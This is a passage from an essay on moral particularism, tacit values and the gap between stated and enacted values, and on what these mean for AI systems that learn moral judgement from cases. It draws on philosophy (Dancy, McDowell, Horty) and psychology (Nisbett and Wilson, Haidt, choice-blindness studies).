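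John McDowell reached a related conclusion with a different argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). A kind person reliably sees what kindness requires. McDowell argues that however carefully she wrote this knowledge down as a set of rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically would seem wrong to her. She knows what to do by being someone "who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

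McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to dispute the claim that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule, even if she can't state it. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is carrying on as before. The teacher can give a more explicit rule, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too, so at some point the teacher has to rely on the pupil's sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If this is true even of arithmetic, the lack of a formula for kindness doesn't show that kind people act irrationally. It also means that an AI system given a written principle still has to learn from examples what applying it correctly looks like.

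### Three claims about principles

The word "particularism" covers several claims, and they have very different consequences for a machine. Some particularists say that there are no true moral principles. Dancy suggests that the most defensible version is more cautious, and holds that good judges don't need principles even if some are true. McDowell's claim is that no finite code captures good judgement. (Richard Holton holds a variant in which a principle explains every moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all.)

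If good judges don't need principles, a neural network might also learn to judge well from cases and verdicts without ever stating a principle. Berberich and Diepold (2018) emphasise this parallel in *The Virtuous Machine*, citing Aristotle's remark that practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people come to know through experience. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland points out that wolves and chimpanzees maintain a complex social order without any language in which to state its rules. Their behaviour may still follow regular patterns, so the example supports only the claim that a learner doesn't need stated rules.

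The absence of true principles would not necessarily prevent the network from learning, either. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. One could therefore imagine an endless list of every possible situation with the right verdict beside each. Neither side counts such a list as a principle, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. But a learner that has seen only a tiny part of the list can judge the remaining cases only if they resemble the ones it has seen closely enough.

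Whether the claim about codes is a problem depends on what counts as a code. A trained network is a finite list of numbers and instructions for combining them, so if no finite code could capture good judgement, no digital computer could have it, even one that was never given principles. A speaker at IPM, an Iranian research institute, argued that the more radical versions of particularism would rule out neural networks as well as programs built from explicit rules. But the claim may only be that good judgement can't be captured by a code short enough for a person to state and use. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, calls standards of limited length and complexity "surveyable". A model with billions of adjustable numbers is not limited to surveyable standards, so this weaker claim is almost an argument for using such a model.

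### Holism as arithmetic

Some invented numbers help to show what holism asks of a learner. Suppose that giving people pleasure is worth +2 and that a person's suffering is worth −3. A comedian's joke that pleases a crowd scores +2, and a fall that hurts a man scores −3. Now the crowd watches the man fall and enjoys his pain. Most people would think this worse than the fall alone, so suppose that it scores −5. Adding the two parts gives only −1, and the learner has to find another −4 that applies when both are present. Statisticians call this an interaction:

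total = 2 × pleasure − 3 × suffering − 4 × (pleasure × suffering)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the last term is 0 unless both are present.

A neural network can easily represent this with an internal unit that responds only when both features are present and then adds the −4. With enough units, a network can do the same for any combination of features. Holism therefore rules out learners that can only add, such as the models that scored each kidney patient by a weighted sum, but not more flexible ones.

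Finding the right interactions from examples is much harder than representing them. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs that might interact, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,576 possible combinations of values. The 32,000 anecdotes in *Scruples*, the dataset of forum posts, could cover at most about 3 per cent of these combinations. If the right verdict in each combination were unrelated to the verdicts in the others, a model could learn all 32,000 perfectly and still have to guess the remaining 97 per cent. If only single features and pairs mattered, it would have to estimate about 210 numbers, and a few thousand varied cases might be enough. Using a more flexible model doesn't solve this problem, because it can fit the same cases in many ways that give different verdicts on new ones.

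The form of the data can hide interactions too. If a dataset records only "wrong" or "not wrong", totals of −1 and −5 get the same label, so a model that simply adds the values and gets −1 will appear correct even when the true total is −5. The mistake shows up only in cases near the point where the verdict changes. For example, if the man's fall also raises money for a hospital, worth +3, simple addition gives +2, but the true total is −2.

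Even exact totals would not show whether the pleasure is still worth +2, with something else subtracting 4, or has itself become worth −2, because the sum is the same either way. Dancy would favour the second description, and a witness who says "it was their laughing that made it so horrible" gives some evidence for it.

The size of the problem also depends on which features the learner starts with. If it already has a feature for enjoying another person's pain, it needs only one weight for that feature and doesn't have to learn an interaction. Language models probably start with many such features, because they learn from text full of words like "gloating". This may be their biggest advantage over a system that starts from a list of neutral facts.

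Dancy would object to the exercise, because particularists usually deny that any fixed formula combines reasons into a verdict. Particularists explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, and Selim Berker has argued that it is hard to say what this means without such a formula.

### Could anyone learn a concept that has no pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern in how facts determine what is right. In their example, we think someone was wrong to break a promise, then right when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. They argue that people learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts, which nobody could learn to do if right acts had nothing in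 common that could be described without moral words.

This is probably the most serious objection to particularism, and it applies directly to machines. If it succeeds, a system can learn moral judgement from cases only by finding a pattern in right acts, and the generalist may call that pattern a principle that nobody has yet written down.

Some particularists reply that the pattern is visible only in moral terms. Right acts may have in common that they are kind or fair, even though kind acts have no common "shape" in neutral terms. Tsu defends this position in *Shapelessness and predication* and finds no compelling argument against it from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The reply works better for people than for machines. A language model receives strings of text, and if it learns to tell which new acts are cruel, it learns this from patterns in those strings. If cruelty had no pattern the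 model could detect, people would have to tell it whether each new act was cruel.

People who describe a situation often tell the model what matters in it. A nurse's account of events on a ward includes a good deal of judgement about what mattered, while the ward's log includes none. A model could therefore seem wise about situations that a thoughtful person has already described, and do much worse with the log. Anyone could test this by giving a model both records of the same events. If its verdicts on the logs were much less reliable, even when the logs contained all the relevant facts, the model would have been relying partly on the narrators' moral judgement.

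In his own reply, Dancy compares moral concepts to the word "and". Someone who thinks that "and" always joins two separate facts will be puzzled by "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers know a range of uses for the word and can recognise new ones, even though no core meaning runs through them all. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that it can make. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues that learning from examples does not require the kinds of similarity that only a generalist would accept.

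Language models strengthen this reply in one respect, because they learned to use "and" correctly in new sentences without being given a definition. But they learned it from an enormous number of examples in which similar uses cluster together, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could fairly say that clusters are a kind of pattern. If so, their objection defeats the claim that right acts have no pattern of any sort, but not the claim that good judges don't need principles, and many particularists could accept that.

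Particularists would still need to explain how people learn moral judgement. Nate Jackson notes in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* that they reject the usual picture of moral education as learning rules and applying them. *Unprincipled moral learning*, a dissertation on Dewey and Dancy, finds that Dancy's work lacks adequate resources for replacing that picture.

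### Jack, Jill and the imposed burden

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. In a 2013 article in *Topoi*, Guarini tested this idea with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description adds details from a list of six motives and eight consequences. The network reads one phrase at a time. It has 24 internal units and another 24 that act as a short-term memory, storing a copy of the internal units' values for use with the next phrase. Its single output should be 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is not.

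Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others, without giving it any moral rules. It learned far better when it had to give provisional verdicts as a case unfolded than when only the final verdict counted. Some networks that could not learn at all from final verdicts learned this way. This may be because a series of provisional verdicts shows which phrase changed the answer, which the network must otherwise work out from the final verdict.

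The most interesting cases were about escaping a burden that someone else had imposed. They resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about a person who wakes up attached to a sick violinist, who will die if disconnected. In these cases, Guarini labelled killing the other person impermissible and allowing them to die permissible, without claiming that these labels were correct. With four cases of each kind in its training set, the network classified all 33 test cases of each kind correctly.

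He then tested what the network had learned. It classified "Jack kills Jill", which was not a training case, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless code and added freedom from an imposed burden as the outcome, the network classified the case as permissible. This suggests that killing counted against an act and escaping a burden counted in favour of it, even when both were present.

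The internal units showed a similar pattern. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, so Guarini could measure which cases the network treated as similar. Along the direction in which the cases varied most, features such as killing and revenge moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. One case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases as a group, although the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that escape outweighs killing in the network's first layer of connections, but killing outweighs escape in the second. The strength of each consideration varies, but its direction stays the same. The case's position would be hard to explain if the network had treated killing to escape a burden as a single, indivisible thing.

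These results are only weak evidence against holism. Simple addition can reproduce the verdicts on imposed burdens. If killing were worth −3, letting die −1 and escape +2, killing to escape would total −1 and letting die to escape +1. A network trained on cases like these doesn't have to learn that a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another, so its failure to learn this tells us little about whether reasons work that way. Guarini also chose the phrases himself, so he had already separated the morally relevant features from everything else. The experiment does show that a very small network can generalise correctly from a few dozen cases without any stated principle. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) describes the network as having implicit reasons that it can't represent or offer to anyone.

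Guarini's argument against the strongest form of holism is independent of the network. If no feature had any tendency of its own, killing would count neither for nor against an act until one knew everything else about it. A learner could then apply nothing from old cases to a new one and would have to store every verdict separately. Dancy recognises this problem and allows that a feature can count for or against an act by default, though particular circumstances can reverse or cancel its effect.

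Guarini offers a way to tell whether a reason has been cancelled or merely outweighed, which isn't always obvious. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people behind him will die unless he moves. In one version they can save themselves only by killing him, in another they have to wound him badly, and in a third they just ask him to try harder. Even if all three acts are permissible, killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to move. If the need to save everyone had cancelled the reason against killing, killing him should seem as innocent as asking. It doesn't, so the reason against killing still counts, but the lives saved outweigh it. This test relies on people's sense of which cases are similar, which may vary, but researchers can ask about it.

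### Principles that allow exceptions

Generalists have long allowed for principles less rigid than "never lie". In 1930 W. D. Ross proposed a list of prima facie duties, which include keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Each duty always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but any of them can be outweighed by the others. Ross offered no formula for settling conflicts between duties and left that to judgement.

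This is still too rigid for Dancy, who thinks that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that this holism does not lead to particularism, because the changes may themselves follow rules. Their example is Kant, who was not a particularist. As they read him, the happiness an act would bring someone is a reason to do it if morality permits both the happiness and the means of getting it, and otherwise is no reason. They propose "default principles", each of which names a feature that gives a reason unless something interferes. They also argue that a wise person can judge new cases reliably only if there are finitely many reasons, and finitely many conditions switch them on and off in regular ways.

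Dancy replies to this kind of proposal that holism would make any principles that survive "cosmic accidents". He also objects that adding every exception to a reason ("she promised, and what she promised was not immoral, and nobody forced her") turns it into an elaborate guarantee that there is a reason in there somewhere. Other critics say that McKeever and Ridge expect too much of wisdom, which might be a wide-ranging skill that still fails in completely new circumstances. That could well be true of people, but if it is also true of models, their judgement may not hold up in situations unlike their training cases.

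John Horty's account of reasons as defaults, which he published in 2007 and developed in a later book, addresses the complaint about elaborate guarantees. It comes from a branch of logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion. A default is a rule such as "if it looks red, conclude that it is red". When defaults conflict, a ranking determines which one prevails. One default can also exclude another from consideration. In the drug example, one default says "if you have taken the drug and it looks red, conclude that it is blue", and another says "if you have taken the drug, ignore the rule about things that look red". Looking red then gives no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, as Dancy says, but every step follows a general rule. Because the exceptions are separate rules, they don't have to be added to the original reason.

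Some rules for the nurse might look like this:

- If a patient asks about her prognosis, tell her.
- If a relative asks for silence, say nothing.
- When these conflict, the patient's question ranks higher.
- If the patient has said that she doesn't want to know, ignore the relative's wishes and follow hers.

Horty's work shows that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another within a system of general rules, so examples like the torturer's brow can't establish particularism by themselves. It doesn't show that anyone could write down enough of these rules for a hospital, or that the list would ever end. But a learner could reasonably guess that moral reasons work like Horty's defaults, with most features usually counting in one direction and a modest number of conditions accounting for the exceptions. If that guess is right, the learner's task is far closer to estimating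 210 numbers than to memorising a million combinations.

Principles may also protect people from special pleading, the habit of treating one's own case as an exception. Dancy admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one can always find some difference between a given act and a plain duty. An AI system that learned only from cases might have the same weakness, and users would have an incentive to point out such differences. A nurse who wanted to avoid an awkward conversation could keep adding details about the son until the system agreed with her.

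### What the nurse's account leaves out

The nurse's account brings together the woman's direct question, the two earlier questions that nobody answered, the nurse's sense that the woman already knew, the sister who needed time to arrive, the son's request and the half-promise to him. This makes it more useful to a learner than a general remark that honesty matters. According to *Unprincipled moral learning*, Dancy thinks that people justify a moral decision by narrating it to show how its important features relate to each other. On this view, the nurse's account is the right sort of thing to learn from.

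The nurse's regret about the son also helps, because it adds information that a verdict alone would leave out. It suggests that the half-promise still counted but was outweighed, like the case against killing the man in the cave. If the woman's question had cancelled the half-promise, the nurse would have little to be sorry about.

What the account lacks is the nearby cases in which she would have decided differently. It contains one hint, the man whom she told to wait for the doctor, but he may have differed from the woman in a dozen ways. An interviewer could ask her about two of them. Suppose that a doctor had been due on the ward within the hour on the man's day, and that nobody had put him off before. Her answers might be:

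| Is a doctor due within the hour? | Has the patient already asked twice? | What the nurse would do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Tell the patient |
| Yes | No | Ask the patient to wait |
| No | Yes | Tell the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Tell the patient |

These invented answers explain her treatment of the man and show that a doctor's arrival changes her decision only when the patient hasn't already been kept waiting, but they don't show why. Addition would give the same four results if telling starts at +1, a doctor's arrival is worth −2 and two unanswered questions are worth +2. Or two unanswered questions might stop the doctor's arrival from counting at all.

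Her reasons could show which explanation is right. She might say, "I'd have liked the doctor to do it, but I couldn't make her wait again." In that case the nurse still sees a reason to wait for the doctor, and might do so if the doctor were already walking down the corridor. Or she might say, "By then, 'wait for the doctor' was just another way of not answering her." That suggests the usual reason for waiting no longer applied, and a doctor in the corridor would make no difference. A learner with only the four verdicts would have to guess which explanation was right.

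Few people would have the patience to answer four questions about each of 190 pairs. The nurse's account has six considerations, which make only 15 pairs, and she can narrow those down by saying which considerations she suspects affect each other. This may be the best argument for collecting reasons alongside verdicts, since even an incomplete reason can help a researcher decide where to look for a change of mind.

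Particularism is therefore a reason to collect small sets of contrasting cases around real decisions, with a verdict and a reason for each, rather than many unrelated cases. Each set should change one detail at a time and then some details together, and should include cases in which a familiar reason stops mattering or supports the opposite verdict. Case repositories already vary details in this way. Delphi's results offer some support for this approach, since it learned more from acts described in context than from acts alone. Developers could hold some sets out of training and check that the model changes its verdict where people do, which is a harder test than average accuracy.

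The John Templeton Foundation describes a project with similar aims that combines guided audio journals and values questionnaires with decisions in hundreds of moral dilemmas. The researchers annotate each dilemma with the features needed to tell one way of deciding from another, and they plan to compare people with AI systems on the same basis.

Contrasting cases from one ward would mostly teach a machine that ward's habits. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, warns that a machine that learns from particular circumstances may adopt their biases. If every nurse on the ward gave way to sons more readily than to daughters, changing the doctor's timetable would not reveal this bias. Somebody would have to think of changing the son into a daughter, and even then the nurses might sincerely say that it made no difference to them.

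## Values people judge by but cannot state

If nurses defer to sons more readily than to daughters and sincerely deny it, their written accounts won't mention the difference. Such a preference is a tacit value, one that shapes a person's judgements but that they do not or cannot state. Values stay tacit for different reasons, and a learner is more likely to recover some than others.

### Three meanings of "tacit"

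Some values go unsaid because everyone takes them for granted. A nurse may not write that she gave bad news in private, but she could explain why if asked. Other values, such as a preference for sons, influence people without their knowledge, so asking about them produces a wrong answer or none. Part of what a good nurse knows may be a skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as seeing from patients' faces whether they want the truth.

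Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and how sharply she must turn depends on her lean and her speed. A physicist can write down the formula, but most cyclists don't know it, and learning it wouldn't keep them upright because they couldn't do the calculation in time. A machine could, so a rule that is useless to the person who follows it might still be worth giving to a machine, if an observer can work out what it is.

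Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that skill can't always depend on consulting a rule first. A person can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well meant consulting a second rule, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on, and would never act. So the nurse's skill at being honest without being cruel can't consist entirely of rules, even if she can recite many. This leaves open how much of the skill someone else could describe.

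Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended the idea to ethics in *What Is Morality?* (1990). They describe five stages of learning, from the novice who follows rules to the expert who sees what to do without deliberating. They had a chess master add up numbers, about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker player, so he can hardly have been reasoning his way to each move. The brothers think ethical experts also begin with rules such as "never lie" and eventually stop using them. They warn that an expert who has to state her rules will fall back on the ones she learned as a beginner. That would explain why a nurse with twenty years' experience might answer with a phrase from her training.

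In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, jointly concluded that it deserves trust only where situations follow regular patterns and people get feedback from which to learn them. Chess players get this feedback because they lose when they play badly. Hospital wards give quick feedback on some things, such as whether a patient becomes distressed, but almost none on others, and the nurse may never learn whether she was right to tell the dying woman. A confident judgement that someone cannot explain could therefore be expertise or just habit.

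### Reasons anyone could have guessed

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence that people misreport their own reasons. Some of that evidence concerns moral conduct. People who overhear what sounds like a stranger having an epileptic seizure are less likely to help when more people overhear it with them. Latané and Darley, who discovered this, asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants always said no.

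In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name the first detergent that came to mind. Cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students gave explanations like "My mother uses Tide", which may have been true without being the cause of the increase.

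Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by observing the cause directly. They gave students a harrowing extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's filthy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it made the extract more moving. Students who had read the shorter version were then shown the missing passage, and they predicted much the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on the same common-sense theory.

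On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible. A patient's direct question fits that description, so the nurse may well be right that it influenced her. If a relative's sex also influenced her, she might not recognize it, because it would seem to her neither an obvious nor a plausible cause.

The experiments don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of four identical pairs of stockings, whereas the nurse had several good reasons for telling the truth. The bystanders are a more worrying precedent because their decision was serious.

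Developers could borrow the comparison with outsiders by giving people who have never worked on a ward the facts of many cases and asking why each nurse acted as she did. If the outsiders' guesses matched the reasons the nurses gave, those reasons could still be true, but a learner would get little from them that it couldn't have guessed. The earlier calculation likewise showed that a reason provides little information if most people would offer it whatever their motive.

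### Which principles can people state?

Researchers have to show that someone uses a principle before they can show that she can't state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this with pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect. On a website, 332 volunteers rated harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, average ratings differed significantly in the direction that one of three principles predicted. Volunteers then explained why they had rated the two dilemmas differently, for up to five pairs on which their own ratings had followed a principle.

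The table gives one pair of dilemmas for each principle. In all of them, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless something stops or diverts it.

| Principle | Example of a worse and a less bad case | Gave an adequate reason | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference | Blamed a slip or assumed extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | Pulling a lever to drop a man in the boxcar's path; not pulling a lever that would save him from dropping | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
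| Harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it | Pushing the man off a bridge; dropping him with a lever | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Dropping the man so that his body slows the boxcar; diverting the boxcar, which also drops him | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

Cushman and colleagues counted an explanation as adequate if it mentioned a factual difference that could account for the volunteer's two ratings. Even by this generous standard, fewer than a third of the explanations were adequate for the principle about means and side effects. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) examined the same principle in a larger online study.

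Some volunteers said that they had clicked the wrong button, and some of them probably had. But such mistakes should be equally common for all three principles, and volunteers gave this explanation for 9 per cent of all the contact and side-effect pairs they judged, compared with 5 per cent of the action pairs. The side-effect principle also changed most ratings only a little, which is a more serious problem. In four of its six pairs, the average difference was 0.3 points or less. More of the individual differences in those pairs may have been due to chance, in which case the volunteers had nothing to explain. The contrast between principles remained when Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of these differences, though with only 18 pairs this check can't be very precise.

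Someone who correctly explains a judgment with a principle may not have used that principle to make it. They could have worked out the difference between the two dilemmas on the spot, when they saw them side by side. Cushman and colleagues suspect that this happened with the principle about physical contact, because people often identified it and then rejected it. One volunteer said their original view "is hard to justify now".

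A machine trained only on the ratings would learn to treat physical contact as morally important, and some of the people who gave those ratings would object. Putting a principle into words gives people a chance to reject it. The principle about side effects is harder to classify. Philosophers have long debated it as the doctrine of double effect, but Cushman and Young (2011) found that the same distinction affects how people think about events with no moral content. It may come from how people represent causes in general. If so, a developer has to work out whether it is a value people hold or a quirk in how they see events, and can't do that from the ratings alone.

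### "It's just wrong"

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people generally reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He drew on an unpublished study of 31 students he had run with two colleagues. An interviewer told the students about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. When students said that this would cause harm, the interviewer reminded them that in the story it hadn't. Many ended up saying they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. The share who thought the siblings' behaviour was all right rose from 20 per cent at the start to only 32 per cent by the end.

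Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students did have reasons, but the interviewer wouldn't accept them. To check whether people believe the story, they first asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer. The average rating was 25 out of 100.

They then ran a similar interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. These 15 may not have been dumbfounded, however, because none of the 21 believed that the siblings' behaviour would have no bad consequences. Ten had also objected that incest breaks a moral rule, which a lack of harm cannot refute, and seven of these ten still went on to say they had no strong reason. When the interviewer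 pointed out the inconsistency, most students explained that they had felt under pressure or thought they had to answer as if no harm could happen.

In a third study, only 14 of 53 students both believed that the siblings' behaviour was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless called it wrong. In interviews, two revised one of their answers and one said he had only been reporting the usual view. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53. (He was also one of only 14 whom this test could have caught, which makes the result less striking.)

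Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. *Reasons or rationalizations*, a reply to their work, argues that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that a judgement rests on it. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found dumbfounding rates of 16 and 20 per cent in the two parts of their last study, or 24 and 32 per cent if they also counted bare declarations such as "it's just wrong". So dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than Haidt's interviews suggested.

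Anyone who collects people's moral reasons for an AI to learn from should note how the interviewer behaved. A chatbot that keeps challenging people's reasons can make them withdraw ones they still hold. The transcript would then suggest that they were judging by a value they couldn't state, when they had already stated an ordinary one.

Reasons can also change people's moral judgements. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people the story of Julie and Mark, then either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because of inbreeding, which contraception prevents. People who read it judged the siblings less harshly than those who read the weak one, but only if they had an extra two minutes to think. An account written after a week's reflection may therefore express a different,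 and possibly better, judgement than the one that produced the act.

### Arguing for the other side

Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason for a choice that was not the real reason. It is usually hard to detect because nobody knows the real reason, so Swedish researchers secretly changed the choice instead. In the first such experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding a photograph. Sometimes the researchers had used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 per cent of these swaps went unnoticed at the time. Some people explained their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been the reason for it.

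Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested for this failure to notice, known as choice blindness, in moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements. For some people these were general principles, and for others they were positions on current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to combat terrorism. When people turned back to the first page to explain their answers, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

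People corrected just under half of the reversals, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of people accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, judged that 53 per cent had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People noticed reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals when their original rating had been at the end of the scale.

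Perhaps these people had no settled opinion. They may also have seen good arguments on both sides, as many people do with surveillance, and offered the ones that fitted the answer in front of them. In that case, a learner could still use their explanations as evidence of which considerations they think are relevant, but the explanations would be poor evidence of how they weigh them.

The result is also relevant to the values cards that Klingefjord and colleagues collected with a chatbot. A participant who approves a card that misdescribes her may then defend it convincingly. Researchers could measure this by giving a few participants an altered card, counting how many object, and then telling them about the change.

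A justification can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice, because it shows what standard a person is willing to be held to. Once the nurse has said that patients have a right to know, a colleague can ask why the man she put off had no such right. A developer who wants a standard for a model, rather than an explanation of the nurse's behaviour, could learn from that commitment. But a justification shows little commitment if the person will argue for the opposite a few minutes later. Hall and colleagues tested only answers marked on a scale, and answers that people have written out and defended to colleagues might be harder to reverse.

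### What many accounts show together

A learner may be able to find a value that no single author could state. The side-effect principle shows how. In the boxcar pair, the average difference between the two ratings was 0.50 points, but people varied a lot around that average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.68. One person's ratings reveal almost nothing. The uncertainty in an average, which statisticians call its standard error, shrinks as the number of people, n, grows:

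standard error = 1.68 / √n

With 332 people, the uncertainty is 0.09, and the difference is more than five times that. With about 45 people, the difference would still have been twice the uncertainty, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The principle is therefore easy to find in the ratings, although it is missing from most of the explanations.

Riedl and Harrison hoped for something similar from stories. This can work if the value shows in what people write. It may show in their verdicts, as with the boxcar, or in what they emphasize. For example, nurses who never mention privacy as a value might keep describing how they looked for an empty room. The value may also show in their wording. If nurses tend to write that sons "asked" and daughters "interfered", a model trained on a thousand of their accounts could pick up a preference that every one of them would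 deny.

Ordinary accounts are much harder to compare than the boxcar dilemmas because they differ in dozens of ways at once. If sons on this ward usually visit in the evening, when no doctor is around, a learner can't tell whether nurses are responding to the son or to the hour. More accounts will help only if some sons come in the morning. The pattern also describes the nurses as a group, so, like averaged preference labels, it can hide sharp differences between them. A learner that finds the preference for sons has no reason to treat it differently from the concern for privacy unless somebody asks the nurses which of the two they would endorse.

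If nurses all take a value for granted, such as giving bad news in private, and never mention it, collecting more of their accounts won't reveal it. Accounts by other people can fill some of these gaps. A daughter might complain that her mother was in a corridor, with a cleaner listening, when a nurse told her she was dying. Student nurses ask why they should close the curtain, and staff who move from other hospitals notice customs that long-serving staff no longer see. A large language model has probably learned from many complaints and training manuals of this kind, so it starts with more of this shared background knowledge than the story-reading systems had.

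Perception is harder to recover from a written account. A nurse who writes "I think she knew" about a patient is stating a conclusion. The nurse may have based it on a look, or on a pause before the patient's second question, and might not be able to say which. A model can learn from her account what to do once it is clear that a patient knows, but not how to tell. The account can also lose timing, since "I said no" reads the same whether the nurse said it at once or after ten seconds' silence.

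A video of the nurse would record her ten-second silence before she answered the patient, but not the reason for it. She may have been giving the patient a chance to take the question back, or working up the courage to answer. Demonstrations suit tasks like driving because they show skill that nobody has put into words, and a robot could learn from this one to wait ten seconds before giving bad news. An assistant that answers by text needs to know the reason for the silence, because a delay on a screen looks like a slow connection. If the nurse was letting the patient withdraw the question, the assistant could ask the patient whether she wants to know.

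### Interviews that go back over the event

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire, suddenly felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. When Klein's team took him through the events again, he recalled that the fire hadn't responded to water as it should have, the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and it was oddly quiet.

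Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described the interview technique, called the critical decision method, in 1989. A person recounts one difficult incident without interruption. The interviewer builds a timeline from it, picks out the points where the person could have acted differently, and returns to each. The interviewer then asks what the person saw and heard, what she was trying to achieve, whether the situation reminded her of an earlier one, and what someone with less experience might have missed.

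Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with experienced neonatal intensive care nurses, who could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection. The follow-up questions brought out more warning signs than the nurses had given unprompted. Of the 70 signs the nurses described, 25 did not appear in the medical literature of the time. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared related interviews with surgeons' own descriptions of an emergency operation. Surgeons who described it from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions, and those who had instruments to hand left out nearly half. That study included only ten surgeons, and its standard of completeness came from the same kind of interview.

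The dying woman's nurse might add something like this (the passage is invented):

> She'd stopped asking what was in the drip. Every morning before that she wanted to know. And on the Wednesday she had her address book out on the blanket. I don't remember thinking anything about it, but I sat down, and I don't usually sit down.

A learner could use these details with the next patient. But the nurse may have produced them as the stocking-buyers produced their reasons, by thinking of what would plausibly have told her that the woman knew. Detailed questions give a person more chances both to remember and to invent. Researchers can check the babies' warning signs against a blood test. To check whether the address book was a sign that the woman knew, they would have to ask other patients how much they knew before anyone told them, and see whether those who had guessed were the ones putting their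 affairs in order.

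## What people say and what they do

A nurse may know what she values, describe it honestly, and still act differently when she is face to face with a patient's son. Her stated values then differ from her enacted values, the ones her conduct shows. Psychologists have measured this gap by putting people in situations where doing the right thing requires some sacrifice.

### Money and another person's pain

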